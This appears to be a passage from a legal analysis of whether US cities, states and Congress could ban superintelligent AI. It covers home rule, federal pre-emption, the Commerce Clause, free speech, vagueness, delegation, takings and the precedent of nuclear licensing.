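The limit on fines has changed since the state published that copy. The Act now allows up to $7,500 for a second or later violation, so Bloomington could have tripled its fine for repeat offenders. The higher limit does not apply to traffic and parking offences, according to LegalFix's *Powers specifically withheld*.

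The limit on private lawsuits is a bigger problem for Rollo, who hoped people could use local laws to sue AI companies for harm. Someone injured by a banned system could still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law and cite the violation as evidence of carelessness, but a resident who was merely worried would probably have no case.

The bar on elections would probably have invalidated the provision for a 95 percent vote, which the council removed. Even without that bar, one council generally cannot bind the next. So a later council could probably repeal the whole ordinance, including the requirement of 99.9999 percent scientific certainty if it survived the amendments. Monterey Park could protect its data centre ban with a public vote because California gives city voters the power to pass ordinances themselves.

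Home rule therefore limits what a city can ban but does not rule out a ban. Bloomington could probably forbid the supply of an AI system within city limits and impose modest fines, although no Indiana court has decided whether a city may restrict an AI model in this way.

### When a higher law displaces a lower one

Indiana can take these powers back. The Local Solutions Support Center, which advises local governments, points out that the Home Rule Act does not protect cities from state pre-emption. The state has imposed many more restrictions this century, according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Home Rule*. In 2016, for example, the legislature barred cities from restricting plastic bags.

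California's frontier safety law, SB 53, already does something similar for AI by displacing local ordinances adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore probably could not copy Bloomington's ordinance. Most of Rollo's hundreds of cities would have to be in other states.

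Federal law can displace state and local law in three ways. Congress can expressly override state and local law, it can regulate a subject so thoroughly that states and cities cannot add their own rules, or a state or local rule can conflict with a federal one. All three require an act of Congress or a rule made by an agency using power that Congress gave it.

President Trump has tried to restrain the states by executive order. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband grants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a president generally cannot pre-empt state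 law by order, and this order does not claim to.

The threat to grants is also legally weak. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that only Congress can authorise new conditions on federal money, and that the conditions must be clear to states in advance. By contrast, Congress itself barred states from regulating airline fares and routes, an example given in Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

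In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission took the position that a law like Colorado's AI Act would be pre-empted to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. That reply is a little too broad, because a valid federal regulation can pre-empt state law, but a policy statement is only an agency's opinion.

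Federal pressure can matter before a judge rules, as in Colorado. The state's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not the risk of extinction. Musk's company xAI sued over it on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department then joined the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. On 14 May the governor signed a weaker replacement. Colorado had already delayed the law once, so the lawsuits may not explain the change. Still, a city the size of Bloomington would find it much harder than a state to pay for a long case against the federal government.

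Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of pre-emption that would affect a state ban on superintelligence very differently. The table draws on GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would displace | Likely effect on a state ban | Status |
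|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | State AI laws generally | Suspends it | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| House draft, June 2026 | State laws on AI development, for three years | Suspends a ban on training, perhaps not one on deployment | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Probably none, because a ban is none of these | Sponsor is rewriting it |
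| FRONTIER Act, outline of November 2026 | State laws less protective than the federal one | Survives if a court considers a ban "more protective" | Full text not released |

A developer could argue that a ban is less protective than it looks because it also blocks research on defences against dangerous AI. The November outline does not specify who would decide this.

Industry wants the states to have less freedom to regulate AI. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, said that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year suspension because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". But Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic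 risks that cross state lines, and extinction is the clearest example.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes a broad suspension of state laws less likely.

A bare suspension might also face a challenge in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to legislate. Congress can displace state laws only by regulating private parties or giving those parties rights. A court could probably read a suspension as giving developers a right to work free of state rules, similar to the right airlines have, but no court has decided this.

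A federal pre-emption law can completely override a state or local ban, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Until it does, a state can act unless the Constitution itself forbids it.

### A service run from another state

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this a limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, on what states can do even when Congress has passed no law. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats both alike is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

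The most useful recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the argument that a law is invalid merely because it has large effects in other states, and a majority of five dismissed the challenge. The other four would have let the producers try to prove that the burden was excessive.

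Suppose Indiana banned the sale of superintelligence to Indiana customers, and a company in Oregon wanted to sell it there. The law would treat Indiana and Oregon companies alike and apply only to sales in Indiana, so *Ross* strongly supports it. If Indiana exempted its own developers, the law would probably fail, as a second commentary from the Institute for Law & AI explains. If Indiana fined the Oregon company for training a model that nobody in Indiana could buy, it would be regulating conduct with no connection to the state, which the *Ross* court still treated as a serious problem.

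California's pork law also suggests a stronger measure. Under that law, farmers in Iowa can sell pork in California only if their pigs are kept to California's standards. A large state could similarly bar from its market any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The state would not be banning training elsewhere, but developers that wanted customers in the state would have a good reason to stay below the limit.

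The Harvard Law Review essay argues that online services can now follow different rules in different states, because platforms can locate users and adjust their products accordingly. It therefore considers the reasoning in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997) out of date. In that case, a federal court in New York accepted companies' argument that online services could not do this, and struck down a state law on online material harmful to minors because publishers could not tell where their readers were. The essay cites the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which upheld age checks for pornography sites in Texas. *Paxton* was a free-speech case, so it supports the essay's argument only indirectly.

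A city ban is more vulnerable on this point than a state ban. A company can usually tell from an internet address which state a customer is in, but may confuse Bloomington with a neighbouring town. Billing addresses would help with paid subscriptions, but less with free ones. The burden would grow if hundreds of cities each used a different definition. A challenger could also argue that the local benefit is tiny, since a system that escaped in Oregon would be as dangerous to Bloomington's residents as one that escaped locally. Judges would probably be reluctant to put a value on a small reduction in the risk of extinction, and several justices in *Ross* thought courts were unsuited to weighing costs against moral benefits.

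The Justice Department might not be able to bring such a case. Companies that have lost money usually bring these cases, and according to Mondaq's *White House Issues One Rule Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation*, states are likely to dispute whether the executive branch can. A developer could sue instead. Courts would probably hold that the Commerce Clause limits a state to regulating what happens within its borders, including sales there, but no court has applied *Ross* to a ban on an AI system.

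### Whether a model is speech

Programmers have persuaded several courts that the First Amendment protects code. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and the rules treated posting it on the internet as exporting it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained publishing, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

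The government can sometimes regulate code even when it is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Such a law must serve an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary.

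A ban on superintelligence fits this reasoning well because legislators want to stop a system from escaping control, whatever opinions it expresses. Training is also further from speech than posting a program is, because it produces weights that engineers don't write and nobody can read as an argument. A ban on training runs would still let engineers publish and discuss the training code they write.

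In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take the opposing view. They argue that the First Amendment protects much of what language models produce, partly because users have a right to receive information. If so, a ban on deploying a model would restrict speech much as a ban on a printing press would. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's output does not communicate any person's message, because the model's developers do not choose or know what it will write. Even if Volokh and his colleagues are right, a court might uphold a ban on all superintelligent systems that was based on the danger they pose.

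Recent cases are about the content of AI output. According to a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes because the laws could deter parody and satire. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and xAI has challenged it on free-speech grounds. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months before suing. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The company has appealed. The case may produce one of the first rulings on whether a state can ban something an AI tool does, though a ban on a system that makes illegal images is much easier to defend than a ban on one that answers questions.

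Limits on research would be the hardest to defend legally, because a scientific paper is plainly speech. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, would stop a university from publishing a better way to train language models. The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Free speech protections will therefore probably leave governments able to restrict training and deployment but much less able to restrict papers. Courts have not decided whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech, but a developer could reasonably cite *Junger* to argue that it does.

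### Whether people can tell what is forbidden

A law that punishes people must give them fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave police or prosecutors to decide that for themselves. If it fails either requirement, a court can strike it down as void for vagueness.

Courts are stricter about vague laws when the penalty is prison. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime and then guess how much risk it carried, and their decisions had been inconsistent for years.

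The danger test in the Sanders–Casar bill has a similar weakness. A judge would have to imagine what a system might do and then decide whether that included the disempowerment of humanity, with up to 20 years in prison at stake. The bill's recklessness requirement helps, because an executive who knew of a serious risk would find it harder to claim surprise, but she also has to know what she was risking. The compute threshold should be safe from this challenge, since a developer can calculate its total compute in advance.

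Courts would apply a less strict test to Bloomington's civil fines. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can plan for economic rules and ask officials what they mean. A developer who asked which systems count as "vastly outperforming any human" might not get a useful answer, because city staff would not know either. The clause giving the city "complete enforcement discretion" might also make the ordinance harder to defend, since it left officials to choose whom to pursue.

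A court could strike down a ban as too vague, particularly its criminal penalties, but legislators can usually fix the problem by redrafting. They could name the tests a system must fail, or let an agency publish a list of banned systems. No court has considered a legal definition of superintelligence.

### What Congress can ban, and what it can delegate

Congress would probably base a national ban on its power over interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own medical use, because home-grown plants could affect the national market. Training a frontier model is much more obviously commercial, since a developer buys chips from one state, rents a data centre in another and sells the result across the country. Even a hobbyist who trained a banned model and never sold it would resemble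 the patients in *Raich*. The limits of the commerce power are therefore not a serious obstacle to a national ban.

The bill would also leave many details to a secretary of AI, who would set safety rules and adjust the compute threshold each year. Congress may delegate such decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court last struck down laws for lacking one in 1935. It upheld another broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned charges that fund telephone and internet service.

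An earlier case about drugs is a closer precedent. Chemists were slightly altering banned drugs to make new ones that were still legal, so Congress let the attorney general temporarily ban a substance to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the court unanimously upheld this power, even though people could go to prison for making a drug that only an official had banned. Congress could let an AI secretary list dangerous systems in the same way. The list would also address Cate's complaint about a law against drugs that are "too strong", because developers could consult it.

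An existing agency could not easily impose a ban without a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and halting a major industry surely qualifies. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. To let the secretary decide which systems count as superintelligent, Congress would have to say so explicitly. These doctrines are more likely to delay a ban than defeat it. Companies could challenge each new rule, and a judge might suspend it while the case continued.

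### Companies whose assets lose value

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. AI companies own expensive chips, data centres and models, and a ban could make some of this property worth much less.

If the government confiscated chips for its own use, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment when the government took part of a farmer's raisin crop. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100 chips would cost about $310 million.

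If a rule instead lets owners keep their chips but forbids some uses, courts usually weigh the size of the loss, the owners' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, following *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The companies could still use their chips to run existing models. They would also struggle to claim surprise, since their own chief executives have warned about extinction and asked for regulation.

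Older cases are even less favourable to them. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the court denied compensation to a brewer who said the state's alcohol ban had taken most of his brewery's value. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it let Virginia order the destruction of cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. Similar reasoning could support an order to delete a superintelligent model, although the model might be worth far more than the trees.

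A temporary halt is easier to defend than a permanent one. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), which concerned a 32-month halt on building near Lake Tahoe, the court held that a moratorium is not automatically a taking, even if the owner cannot build anything while it lasts. That helps the proposed national halt on data centres, but the halt has no end date, and the court suggested that moratoria of more than a year deserve particular scrutiny.

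Compensation claims would not normally stop a ban, because a company that wins is entitled to money, not to an order blocking the law. No court has decided what the government would owe for a model it ordered a company to delete. If the government had to pay the model's full market value, Congress might hesitate to pass the ban.

### How Congress took control of nuclear technology

Congress has placed an entire technology under federal control before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly on the materials and plants needed to make nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies make, own and operate reactors, but only with a federal licence. The regulator must refuse a licence if the reactor would be "inimical" to national security or to public health and safety.

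The charter in the Sanders–Casar bill would work much like this licence. The 1954 Act gave the regulator very broad discretion, and courts have accepted that discretion for decades. The Act also shows that a legislature need not prove a machine dangerous before requiring its owner to show that it is safe.

Congress had two advantages in 1946 that it lacks now. Scientists could define the dangerous materials by their chemistry, and the government already owned nearly all of them because it had paid for the wartime bomb project. The Atomic Energy Act cancelled private patents on atomic weapons and provided compensation, which was affordable because few such patents existed. AI companies, by contrast, have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and thousands of developers already have powerful models on their own computers.

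Nuclear law also helps show what a federal licensing system would leave to the states. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The Supreme Court upheld this moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but accepted California's explanation that the state was worried about the cost of plants with nowhere to send their waste. If Congress wrote a similar law for AI, it would probably override a safety ban like Bloomington's, while Seattle could keep refusing data centres because of the strain on its electricity supply.
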